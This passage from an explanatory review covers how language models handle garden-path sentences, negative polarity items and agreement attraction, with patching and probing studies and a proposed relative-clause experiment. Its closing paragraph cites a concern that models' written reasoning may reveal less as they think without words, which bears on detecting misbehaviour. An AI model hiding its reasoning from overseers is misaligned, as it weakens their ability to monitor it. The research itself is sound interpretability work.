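| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |
| Average of nine models | 37% | 101% |

In the two largest models, almost none of the effect remained after Ding replaced the states at "the deer", although the margins of error allow for up to about a fifth of it remaining. In all nine models, "the deer" carried more of the effect than "ran into the woods" did.

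Replacing a state could also weaken the effect just by disrupting the network. To check this, Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with states from the same garden-path sentence with "It was a quiet morning" in front of it. These states still contained the misreading, and 70% to 111% of the effect remained in the seven models tested. So the loss in the main experiment came mostly from removing the misreading.

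A probe could also classify "the deer" as a subject or an object from the states at that phrase, with 96% to 99% accuracy. The probe relies on one direction in the space of possible states. Ding shifted the states along this direction towards "subject", but this removed more of the effect than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The models seem to store the role in several directions, so even a very accurate probe can miss most of the information they use to process later text.

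### An opposite effect

When one garden-path sentence followed another, the surprisal of "cried" in the second rose by an average of only 0.07 bits. It rose reliably in five models and fell reliably in four. If only the misreading carried over, the first sentence should make the second harder, because the model would be more inclined to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed".

Ding's explanation is that models also adapt to the correct structure. After a sentence where the noun turns out to be the subject of a new clause, they assign that structure a higher probability next time. The misreading raises the surprisal of "cried" and the adaptation lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out.

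The two effects depend on different properties of the first sentence. In all 22 models and on both measures, the misreading carried over more when the model more strongly predicted an object after "hunted". In 21 of the 22, the model had less difficulty with "cried" when "ran" was more surprising. This fits an account in which the model learns from its error.

Ding tested the second relation more directly by keeping the beginning of the sentence fixed and changing the ending. This kept the initial misreading the same and varied only the surprise. More surprising endings reduced the later difficulty in three of the five models tested, the same three that had shown the relation when Ding compared different sentences.

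Patching also separated the two effects. Replacing the states at "the deer" lowered the effect on the surprisal of "cried" by 0.4 to 1.6 bits, while replacing those at "ran into the woods" raised it by 0.3 to 2.9 bits. The table has figures near 190% because replacing the later states removes the adaptation that had been counteracting the misreading. Since the two effects oppose each other, the small average change at "cried" is poor evidence that the first sentence had little influence.

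People may adapt in a similar way. *Reanalysis difficulty modulates cumulative structural priming effects in sentence comprehension* (Xiang and Xu, 2021) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly read sentences like "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid". Their garden-path effects shrank, and the structure they had originally preferred became harder to read. Ding notes that later studies found this kind of rapid adaptation small and hard to replicate.

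### Two warnings about human measures

Van Gompel and colleagues compared completions after the garden-path sentence with completions after the comma version. Ding made the same comparison in 12 models. Only four produced reliably more completions with an object after the garden-path sentence, as people do. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models produced reliably fewer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share was 17.6 percentage points lower after the garden-path sentence.

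The main reason is that the models wrote garden-path sentences themselves. Given "While the nurse washed", a model might continue "the baby cried", with no comma. Up to 29% of completions after a garden-path sentence were like this, compared with at most 2.4% after a version with a comma. They count as completions without an object, so in the simple comparison they count as evidence against a lasting misreading. People in the original experiment answered aloud, so punctuation wasn't an issue.

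When Ding excluded these completions, the comparison became positive in all 12 models. This is weaker support than it seems, because excluding completions without an object automatically raises the share that have one. If 40 of 100 completions after a garden-path sentence have an object and 25 are new garden-path sentences, excluding the 25 raises the share from 40% to 53%, even though the model wrote nothing different. The four-sentence comparison is better evidence because it controls for the comma without discarding any completions. It was positive in 11 of the 12 models.

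The other warning is that wrong answers to comprehension questions, such as yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", didn't reliably predict strong priming from the same sentence. In the ten models that could answer the unambiguous control questions, the correlation between the two measures across sentences was between −0.30 and 0.15. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain this, because each measure gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half (correlations of 0.77 to 0.98).

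This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma uses different features to answer questions than to predict the next word. A model may also answer yes because the misreading is plausible, since men often hunt deer. Whatever the reason, wrong answers are a poor measure of how strongly a misreading persists in the network.

### Predictions that failed

Ding recorded the predictions for each confirmatory experiment before collecting its data, and published the failures as well as the successes:

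- On the new sets of sentences, a stronger expectation of an object was supposed to go with a larger effect on the surprisal of "cried". This held in only 6 of 15 models. The predicted relation with the surprise at the disambiguating word held in 9.
- Neither relation carried over to NP/S sentences. For MV/RR sentences, the relation with surprise appeared in six of nine models, but the relation with object expectation appeared in none of eight.
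- Ding tried to strengthen the misreading with sentences like "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn". They were supposed to raise the expectation of an object in over 70% of the sets, but managed only 48% to 64%, so the experiment couldn't test its hypothesis.
- Replacing the states at "the deer" was supposed to remove at least half of the priming effect in every model. It fell short in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B-Base.
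- The simple comparison that van Gompel and colleagues used with people was supposed to work in models too.

Ding also chose the four-sentence comparison after seeing results from the first two models, but the new sentences make it unlikely that this choice produced the main effect. Most of the failures concern what strengthens or weakens the effects, and whether the explanation extends to other constructions. The misreading affected later text after NP/S sentences in 19 of 22 models, but by an average of only about 0.04 bits.

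### Do people keep the misreading for the same reason?

Psycholinguists have proposed several reasons why misreadings linger in people. Readers might not finish reanalysing the sentence, they might keep a memory of the structure they first built, or the wrong meaning might remain after they have corrected the structure. Van Gompel and colleagues' priming results fit either of the first two explanations.

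Slattery and colleagues tested whether readers build the correct structure after a garden path. They tracked people's eyes on sentences that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". "Himself" clashes with "mother", but only for a reader who has worked out that David's mother is the subject of "gave". Readers noticed the clash even after first taking "David's mother" as the object of "telephoned", so they had built the correct structure. In a second experiment, the misreading still interfered with reading the next sentence. Slattery and colleagues conclude that readers don't fully erase the wrong structure when they build the right one.

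Ding sees a parallel in the models, where states at "the deer" encode the old reading and states at "ran into the woods" encode the adaptation to the new one. Part of this parallel follows from the design of transformers, which never revise their states at earlier words and so cannot erase the ones at "the deer". Human memory could have worked differently, so it took experiments to show that people fail to erase a misreading. The models' keeping the old states is therefore almost no evidence that they share a mechanism with people.

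The design doesn't show how the network uses those states when it processes later text. The network might not have stored the object role at "the deer" in a form it could use at later words. It could also have relied on the more recent states at "ran into the woods" instead of the older ones. The amount of priming, the adaptation and the lack of a connection with comprehension answers were also open questions.

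Another of Ding's experiments shows that models don't always retrieve information from where they first stored it. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave Thursday too much probability, 0.8 to 3.3 bits more than when Thursday had been the day of another event. In six of the nine, the answer didn't depend on direct attention to the original statement. The information had reached it through later words, including the correction itself. In the other three, which included the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, the answer depended at least partly on direct attention to the original statement.

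Ding proposes a test for the same two effects in people. Readers would see garden-path sentences with the same beginning but more or less surprising endings, each followed by another garden-path sentence. If only the misreading carries over, the first sentence's ending should not affect how hard the second is to read, because the shared beginning leads to the same misreading. If readers also learn from their error, a more surprising ending should make the second sentence easier.

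## Inside the network: negative polarity items

Agreement and garden-path sentences depend mainly on structure, whereas negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" and "any" also depend on meaning. The words that license NPIs vary widely. "Any" is acceptable after "no", "if", "rarely" and "only", and in questions. A network could learn each of these contexts separately or learn one condition that covers them all. Only a network that has learned a general condition could produce the NPI illusion by misapplying it.

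### A candidate for the general condition

The best-known proposal is that NPIs need a downward-entailing context, one where replacing a general term with a more specific one keeps a true statement true. "No dog barked" implies "No poodle barked", but "A dog barked" doesn't imply "A poodle barked". The main clause of an illusion sentence isn't downward-entailing, because if the authors that no critics recommended have received awards, they haven't necessarily received French awards.

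People seem to be sensitive to this property. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people's judgments of such inferences predicted how acceptable they found NPIs in the same context. But *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) lists questions and "only" as exceptions to the proposal, and notes that linguists have not agreed on any unifying property. NPIs also differ in which contexts they allow. Güven and colleagues point out that "ever" can appear in a question but "either" needs something negative, so "Does she drink milk either?" is wrong.

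### Five tests of BERT

Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences covering nine licensing contexts and used them to test BERT in five ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train BERT to judge single sentences | Perfect on a context it was trained on, usually worse on a new one |
| Check whether it rates the better sentence of a pair higher | Nearly perfect |
| Check whether it judges both sentences of a pair correctly | Worse, when the pair differs in the licensor or the NPI's position |
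| Compare its probabilities for a missing word | 76% to 93% correct when the missing word is the NPI, more variable when it is the licensor |
| Probe its internal states | Good at detecting a licensor, inconsistent at detecting whether the NPI is in the right position |

Probing revealed a weakness in BERT's knowledge of NPIs, although the second test alone would suggest that it had learned almost everything about them. This weakness is relevant to the illusion, in which a licensor is present but in the wrong position. Detecting a licensor takes little knowledge of grammar, since a baseline that ignored word order also did it almost perfectly.

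Warstadt and colleagues also trained BERT on eight contexts at a time and tested it on the ninth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored above 0.9 on conditionals and on sentences with "not", but only 0.58 on simple questions. BERT therefore treated some contexts alike, although it may have learned what they share from this extra training rather than from ordinary text.

### The case for one condition

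Jumelet and colleagues avoided that problem by studying a two-layer LSTM trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text. They recorded its state just before an NPI and trained a probe to distinguish downward-entailing contexts from similar contexts that are not downward-entailing, such as sentences with "rarely" from sentences with "sometimes". The probe was 97% accurate. They then trained the probe on eight of the nine types of context and tested it on the ninth, to see whether the network represented them all in the same way.

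Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe with the network's output weights to check whether the LSTM used this information about downward entailment. The output weights contain a vector for each word, and a word becomes more probable when the network's state points in the direction of its vector. The researchers ranked all 50,000 words by how closely their vectors matched the direction the probe had learned. The median rank of 11 NPIs was 9, so the direction that marks downward entailment is close to the one that makes NPIs more probable.

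However, the probe might have learned only to detect that an NPI was likely. To check, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 40 NPIs from the training text and trained new networks on the rest. The probe was still 95% accurate.

They also tested whether networks can extend NPIs to a context where they have never seen one. For each context, they removed only the sentences where an NPI followed a licensor of that type. For adverbs, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies". The last two columns of this table show how often the network gave the NPI a higher probability in the licensing context than in its counterpart, where chance is 50%:

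| Context | Example of a licensor | Probe accuracy on the unseen context | NPI preference, full text | NPI preference, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | rarely | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Conditionals | if | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Negative determiners | no | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Sentence negation | not | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| Only | only | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| Quantifiers | every | 78% | 79% | 69% |
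| Embedded questions | whether | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| Simple questions | (word order) | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Superlatives | oldest | 66% | 76% | 72% |

Filtering lowered the network's accuracy by 2 to 15 points but never to chance, which is good evidence that it generalised from the other contexts. Jumelet and colleagues accept that the shared property may not be downward entailment. The network might have grouped these contexts by another common feature, without learning which inferences they allow.

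### Patching eight NPI contexts

Kumon and Yanaka reached a different conclusion about transformers. They patched individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) to test whether different constructions depend on the same components.

They compared eight NPI contexts with seven filler-gap constructions, in which a word such as "who" fills a role left empty later in the sentence. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", an object such as "her" must follow. The other filler-gap constructions included relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". The NPI pairs had a similar design. "The host will sleep if the guest eats" can continue with "any", but not if "while" replaces "if".

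For NPIs, their effect score adds up two changes: how much patching lowers the NPI's probability in the licensed sentence, and how much it raises that probability in the unlicensed one. Here is an invented example for one attention head:

| Input | Probability of "any" |
|---|---|
| No students have liked | 0.08 |
| No students have liked, head patched from "The students" | 0.04 |
| The students have liked | 0.01 |
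| The students have liked, head patched from "No students" | 0.02 |

score = log₂(0.08 / 0.04) + log₂(0.02 / 0.01) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

A head with no influence would score 0. If a component carried all the information about the licensor, patching it would swap 0.08 and 0.01, for a score of 3 + 3 = 6 bits.

In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, the same three attention heads had large effects at the verb across the filler-gap constructions. Two are in the eighth layer and one is in the tenth. Feed-forward blocks in early layers process "who", these heads carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward blocks use it to make a prediction. Sentences about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of", produced a different pattern, so these heads don't simply copy any useful earlier word. Kumon and Yanaka also found a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences in larger Pythia models and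 in Gemma 3 1B and 12B.

The NPI contexts shared no such pattern. Information from "no" reached the last word in earlier layers than information from other licensors did. Conditionals and superlatives relied most on different attention and feed-forward blocks. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing combines syntax and meaning in ways that vary between contexts, so that no single mechanism handles them all.

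They also multiplied the outputs of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5. This improved Pythia's accuracy on filler-gap sentences and on agreement when a phrase or clause separated the subject from its verb, and noticeably improved its accuracy on NPIs. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads may track hierarchical structure generally. Pythia may therefore use them to determine whether an NPI's licensor is in the right position, even if the NPI contexts share no mechanism specific to NPIs.

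The evidence against a common NPI mechanism is weaker than the evidence for a common filler-gap one. Kumon and Yanaka report NPI patching only for Pythia 1B, and they compare the patterns by eye instead of measuring their similarity. The score may also exaggerate the differences. Swapping "if" for "while" or "fastest" for "fast" changes the sentence's meaning in ways unrelated to licensing, and the score includes whatever effect this has on the probability of "any". Paape made the same objection to counting only "ever". Scoring a control word such as "the" in the same way would show how much of each pattern is specific to NPIs.

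### A trained method that overfits

Earlier studies often used distributed alignment search, which replaces only part of an internal state. It learns a direction *a* and makes this change:

new state = original state + (source state · *a* − original state · *a*) *a*

Only the component along *a* changes. Training selects the direction that best makes the model continue one sentence as it would continue the other.

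Kumon and Yanaka trained this method on filler-gap constructions and tested it on one they had left out. The method did not generalise when the test sentences used new words and templates, whereas activation patching gave consistent results on both sets. They conclude that the method probably overfitted to details of its training sentences instead of learning the structure. It agreed better with patching when they applied it to single attention heads.

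Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, had found a related problem. They trained the method to make Pythia models produce arbitrary words, "dog" after one type of sentence and "give" after the other, and it often succeeded. On 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia 1B, the method had an average effect score of 10.7, compared with 3.7 for directions taken from ordinary probes. When they subtracted the scores for the arbitrary words, the probe directions scored higher, at 4.2 compared with 3.3 for the method.

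### Why the conclusions differ

Pythia 1B has about 14 times as many parameters as the LSTM, which had 71 million, so it might have room to handle each context separately. But small transformers also show signs of doing so. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 67 million parameters on most of the same Wikipedia text. They then estimated which training sentences had most influenced each grammatical preference, setting aside sentences that contained the construction itself. Different kinds of subject-verb agreement depended on overlapping sets of the remaining sentences, but the three NPI contexts did not group together. This is only modest evidence because the models had not learned one of the three contexts, simple questions, where they got just 31% of the pairs right.

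Architecture doesn't obviously explain the disagreement either. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) repeated the filtering method with both transformers and LSTMs on a wide range of constructions. The transformers predicted text better, but the LSTMs generalised equally well to constructions missing from their training text.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different stages of the same process. Jumelet and colleagues probed the state from which the network directly computes its next-word probabilities. Every context that makes "any" more probable must move that state towards the vector for "any", however the network recognised the context. Kumon and Yanaka studied the components that carry the information to that state. A network could use different components to recognise "no", "if" and "fastest", and still move the final state towards the vector for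 "any" in each case.

Convergence on NPI vectors can't fully explain why the probe worked, because it also worked in networks trained without NPIs. Those networks must have grouped the contexts for some other reason, perhaps because other words are also more common in those contexts. Patching states between contexts would help show how much the contexts share. If patching the state from "No students have liked" into "The host will sleep while the guest eats" made "any" more probable as the next word, even when done at an early layer, the two contexts would share more than the final step of the computation.

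Some larger models do have fairly general representations of negation. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini judge whether one statement followed from another. The representations they found using sentences with "did not" also worked for other forms of negation. They used distributed alignment search, though with extra controls. They didn't test NPIs or contexts such as conditionals.

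### What this means for the illusion

If a model processes each licensor with different components, a misplaced "no" could cause an illusion when a misplaced "did not" doesn't. Zhang, Gibson and Davis found this difference when they measured surprisal at "ever". But Kumon and Yanaka's eight contexts include "no" and leave out "not", so their results don't show whether models use different components for the two licensors.

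Their experiment also contained no illusion sentences. They always replaced a correctly placed licensor with a word that licenses nothing. *CausalGym* has no illusion sentences either. It adapted its tasks from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which includes sentences like "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", but kept only pairs in which both sentences were grammatical. No study appears to have patched a model on illusion sentences. Doing so would show whether the components that respond to a correctly placed "no" also respond to a misplaced one. They should if the illusion is a licensing error rather than a separate association between "no" and "ever".

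Arora and colleagues' results suggest one way a model might avoid the illusion. They traced the influence of "no" in Pythia 1B on sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". The information moves from "no" to "that" in early layers, then to "has" in middle layers, and in later layers to "landed", where the model predicts "any". In "The authors that no critics recommended have ever", the word "no" comes after "that", and a transformer can't revise its state at an earlier word. Information from the misplaced "no" therefore can't pass through "that", which may help the model ignore it.

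Pythia 1B learned this route in stages. At training step 1,000, information went directly from "no" to the last word. The part of the route through "has" appeared by step 2,000, and the part through "that" by step 3,000. This timing fits Paape's results for a slightly larger Pythia model, in which a misplaced "no" had an effect around step 1,000 but none at step 10,000. It is harder to explain why the illusion returned later, because Pythia 1B still routed information through "that" at the end of training.

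## How behavioural tests and internal measurements check each other

The route that Arora and colleagues traced for "no" might explain why a misplaced "no" stopped having an effect partway through training in Paape's tests. Paape could not have found the route by scoring continuations, and a researcher who knew only about the route would have had no reason to look for an illusion that comes and goes.

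### What each kind of evidence adds

Patching depends on a well-matched pair of sentences, and psycholinguists have decades of practice at writing them. Kumon and Yanaka's results on negative polarity items are hard to interpret partly because swapping "if" for "while" changes more than whether the item is licensed. Behavioural studies also supply rival explanations and results that any explanation has to predict. One such result is the attraction that von der Malsburg and Padó found in sentences with an adverb before the verb, where Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit fails.

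Internal measurements can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, Ding used patching to separate two opposite effects of a garden-path sentence that nearly cancelled out in the surprisal of the next sentence.

| Phenomenon | What behaviour suggested | What interventions found | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement attraction | Models confuse the subject with another noun, as people do, but less consistently in relative clauses | An attention head carries the subject's number to the last word | Partly: the head explains correct agreement, but its role in errors is unknown |
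| Garden-path sentences | Models misread the sentence and keep the misreading | States from before the disambiguating word carry the misreading into later text | Mostly, though wrong answers are a poor guide to how strongly the misreading persists |
| Negative polarity items | Models extend "any" and "ever" to new contexts, and some show the illusion | Eight licensing contexts show no common pattern of components in Pythia 1B | Not clearly, and the illusion itself is untested |

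The agreement is closest for garden-path sentences, where Ding used patching on the misleading sentences themselves. In the other two rows, the behavioural studies tested errors, while the patching studies mostly examined how models process sentences correctly.

### Several explanations can fit one network

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them.

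The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit of its neurons as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swapped values exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found such neurons for both algorithms, with 159 different mappings onto the network.

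Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the number. These toy networks don't show how serious the problem is for language models, which are far larger but also learn far more tasks.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. For agreement between words like "these" and "books", the two circuits were 100% and 96% accurate but shared only 5.8% of their connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are still meaningful, but that none of them is *the* mechanism.

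They describe the overlap as close to chance, but in their main example the two sets shared 96 of about 32,500 connections, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. A search this flexible might also assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model doesn't normally use together.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar findings differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted agreement circuits from five Pythia models, using sentences in which a nearby noun differed in number from the subject. Circuits found with rare nouns differed from those found with common nouns, but two circuits found with equally common nouns differed from each other about as much. Circuits were also almost as accurate on groups of nouns other than the one used to find them, losing at most 1.9 percentage points on average. Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that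 the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks in which a cue determined which of two rules to follow. In these networks, the parts specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

This supports claims about algorithms, such as that attention carries the subject's number to the last word, more than claims that one particular head is responsible. But the evidence that the agreement circuits do the same computation is itself behavioural. They succeed on the same sentences, which circuits with different algorithms could also do. Testing the circuits on sentences where the algorithms should make different errors would be more informative.

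*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that conclusions drawn from circuits change when researchers analyse the evidence in other reasonable ways. It cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct. A sensible precaution is to report results from several defensible methods.

### How interventions can mislead

Patching can put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many kinds of intervention and sometimes harmful. In Ding's main experiment, the patched network had processed "the deer" as a subject even though no comma came before it. Ding's control used replacement states that still contained the misreading, so it tested whether replacing states does damage in general,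 but not whether this mismatch does.

A patch can also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this for patches to part of a state, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how often it happens. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also replied that an explanation found this way can still help to predict and control a model. That may be enough for an engineer, but comparing a model with people requires identifying the route it normally uses.

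Setting components to zero can make them appear to carry information that they don't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those they had taken on other questions had almost no effect either. The selected neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, rather than information about a particular city. The comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this on its own.

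Sparse autoencoders add another source of error. The rebuilt state x̂ only approximates the real state x, so an analysis that uses only the features leaves the difference, x − x̂, unexplained. Running the rest of the network on x̂ instead of x also changes the network under study.

Finding plausible features inside a model does not prove how the model works. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Researchers can guard against such false findings by repeating an analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

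Some researchers think autoencoders may be unnecessary. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could study the network directly, but they would still have to show that a neuron causes the behaviour they are studying.

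### Components that don't generalise

A component may matter only for the sentences that led researchers to it. In Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, groups of neurons that changed the answer to one question usually still changed it when the question was rephrased, but had much weaker effects on other questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same blocks. An agreement circuit might therefore include parts that aren't specific to agreement.

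Generalising a finding to another model is harder because the second model's heads and neurons have no obvious counterparts in the first. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that researchers should treat two components as counterparts only if they do the same job. The case is stronger if they also develop in similar ways during training.

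Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team once mainly aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers can explain an error that people and models share by finding out which of a few possible causes produces it, without a complete account of the network.

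### A proposed experiment on relative clauses

Transformers disagree about agreement in relative clauses like "The marines who the officer want to promote". The experiment proposed here would test two explanations of attraction in the models that show it:

- On the retrieval account, attention searches for the verb's subject and sometimes picks out "marines" because it is a subject too, though of a different verb.
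- On the surface-rule account, any earlier plural noun makes a plural verb more likely, by an amount that depends only on its distance from the verb.

Researchers would first run all eight versions of Wagers and colleagues' 48 sets of sentences to find the models with attraction. They would then write 48 new sets around pairs like this:

- The sergeant said the marines who the officer clearly…
- The sergeant met the marines who the officer clearly…

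The two sentences differ only in the verb, which makes "marines" a subject after "said" and an object after "met". Each sentence would also have versions with "marine" and with "officers". The next word would be "has" or "have", which are common enough that rare verbs can't explain any disagreement between models. The adverb forces the network to carry the subject's number to a later position.

The measure would be

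preference = log₂ [P(has) / P(have)]

attraction = preference after "marine" − preference after "marines"

The ratio cancels out any change that affects both verb forms equally. The retrieval account predicts more attraction after "said" than after "met", whereas the surface rule predicts equal attraction after both. Researchers should also test people on these sentences, because a model that treats the two kinds differently is human-like only if people do too.

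More attraction after "said" would not be enough to show that the errors arise during retrieval. The state at "marines" might represent the noun's number more strongly when the noun is a subject, so that the same amount of attention copies more number information. Or, because the attractor comes before the subject here, "marines" might already have distorted the state at "officer", which would be a form of faulty storage.

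Patching can separate these possibilities. An attention head's output is

output = Σ attention weight × information copied

Researchers would run both sentences and transfer one thing at a time from the "met" run to the "said" run: the attention weights at "clearly", the information copied from "marines", or the state at "officer". Here is an invented head that copies −1 from a singular noun and +1 from a plural one:

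| Run | Weight on "officer" | Weight on "marines" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| "met" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "said", with the weights from "met" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

With "marine" instead of "marines", the output would be −0.9 in every row. The plural attractor therefore shifts the output by 0.6 after "said" and 0.2 after "met", and transferring the weights removes the whole difference. Transferring the weights has an effect only in sentences with a plural attractor, because moving attention between two singular nouns changes nothing. In the test with "poster" and "posters", a change in attention weights can likewise affect the output only in the "posters" run.

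Researchers would use half of the new sets to find the relevant heads, by patching each head's output between the "marine" and "marines" versions. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) finds agreement heads in several languages with this kind of patching. The next step could be to block attention from "clearly" to "marines". In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), blocking the corresponding link to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four small networks. If the attractor's number reaches "clearly" directly, both accounts predict that blocking attention to "marines" will reduce attraction, so this test would check the choice of heads without favouring either account.

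The patching needs three controls:

- Transfer the same states from another "said" sentence, which should leave the attraction mostly intact.
- Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model.
- Check whether the patched states are unusual for the model.

For the last of these, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures the distance of a state *a* from the average state μ, taking into account how states normally vary (Σ):

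D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

The default cutoff flags states whose distance D from the average is above 2. This is too strict for long vectors, because D grows with the number of entries. If a head's output has 256 normally distributed numbers, an ordinary state is about √256 = 16 from the average. The cutoff should instead be based on the distances of states in unpatched sentences.

Researchers would fix the heads, the measure and the predictions before looking at the other half of the new sets, which would use different nouns and verbs. They would also test invented nouns. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tests agreement with "wug" and "wugs", using new vectors for these words. Attraction to an invented noun couldn't come from associations between particular nouns and verbs in the original training text. Finally, researchers would block the same heads in the slogan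 sentences to see whether one mechanism causes attraction in both constructions.

Equal attraction after "said" and "met" would refute this retrieval account, provided the estimates were precise enough to rule out a modest difference. A difference that remained after researchers transferred the attention weights would also refute it. Less attraction after "met" would refute the surface rule, because the nearby nouns and their distances from the verb are the same in both sentences. If transferring the state at "officer" or the information copied from "marines" removed the difference, neither account would be right for that model. The results might differ between model families, which would help to explain why the families behave differently on relative clauses.

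### When behaviour is the only evidence

Outside researchers can't do this patching on a closed model such as GPT-5, because its developer doesn't release its internal states. They often can't get exact probabilities either, which makes rare errors hard to study. In von der Malsburg and Padó's slogan sentences, a plural attractor raised the probability of "were" from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,300. Someone who could only sample the next word would expect to see "were" once or twice in 10,000 tries with the singular attractor, and about eight times with the plural one. Frequent errors, such as wrong answers to comprehension questions, are much easier to study by sampling.

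Behaviour can still count against an explanation. If a closed model showed equal attraction after "said" and "met", that would be evidence against the retrieval account. More attraction after "said" would match the retrieval account's prediction but not the surface rule's. It would not show that attention causes the difference, because faulty storage might also produce it. Psycholinguists usually face the same limit when they study people.

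Experiments on open models can strengthen the case that a closed model uses a particular mechanism. Researchers can identify the mechanism in several open model families, derive a prediction that rival explanations don't make, and test it on the closed model. If the prediction holds, the closed model is more likely to use a similar mechanism, but it may differ from the open models in size, training and how much it reasons before answering. GPT-5's accuracy on garden-path questions depended heavily on its reasoning effort, so any claim should specify the model version and reasoning effort setting.

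Asking a closed model to explain its answer can't replace examining its internal states, because the explanation is also behaviour and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey reports growing concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey focuses on detecting misbehaviour, but the same limit applies when a model explains why it thinks the man hunted the deer.
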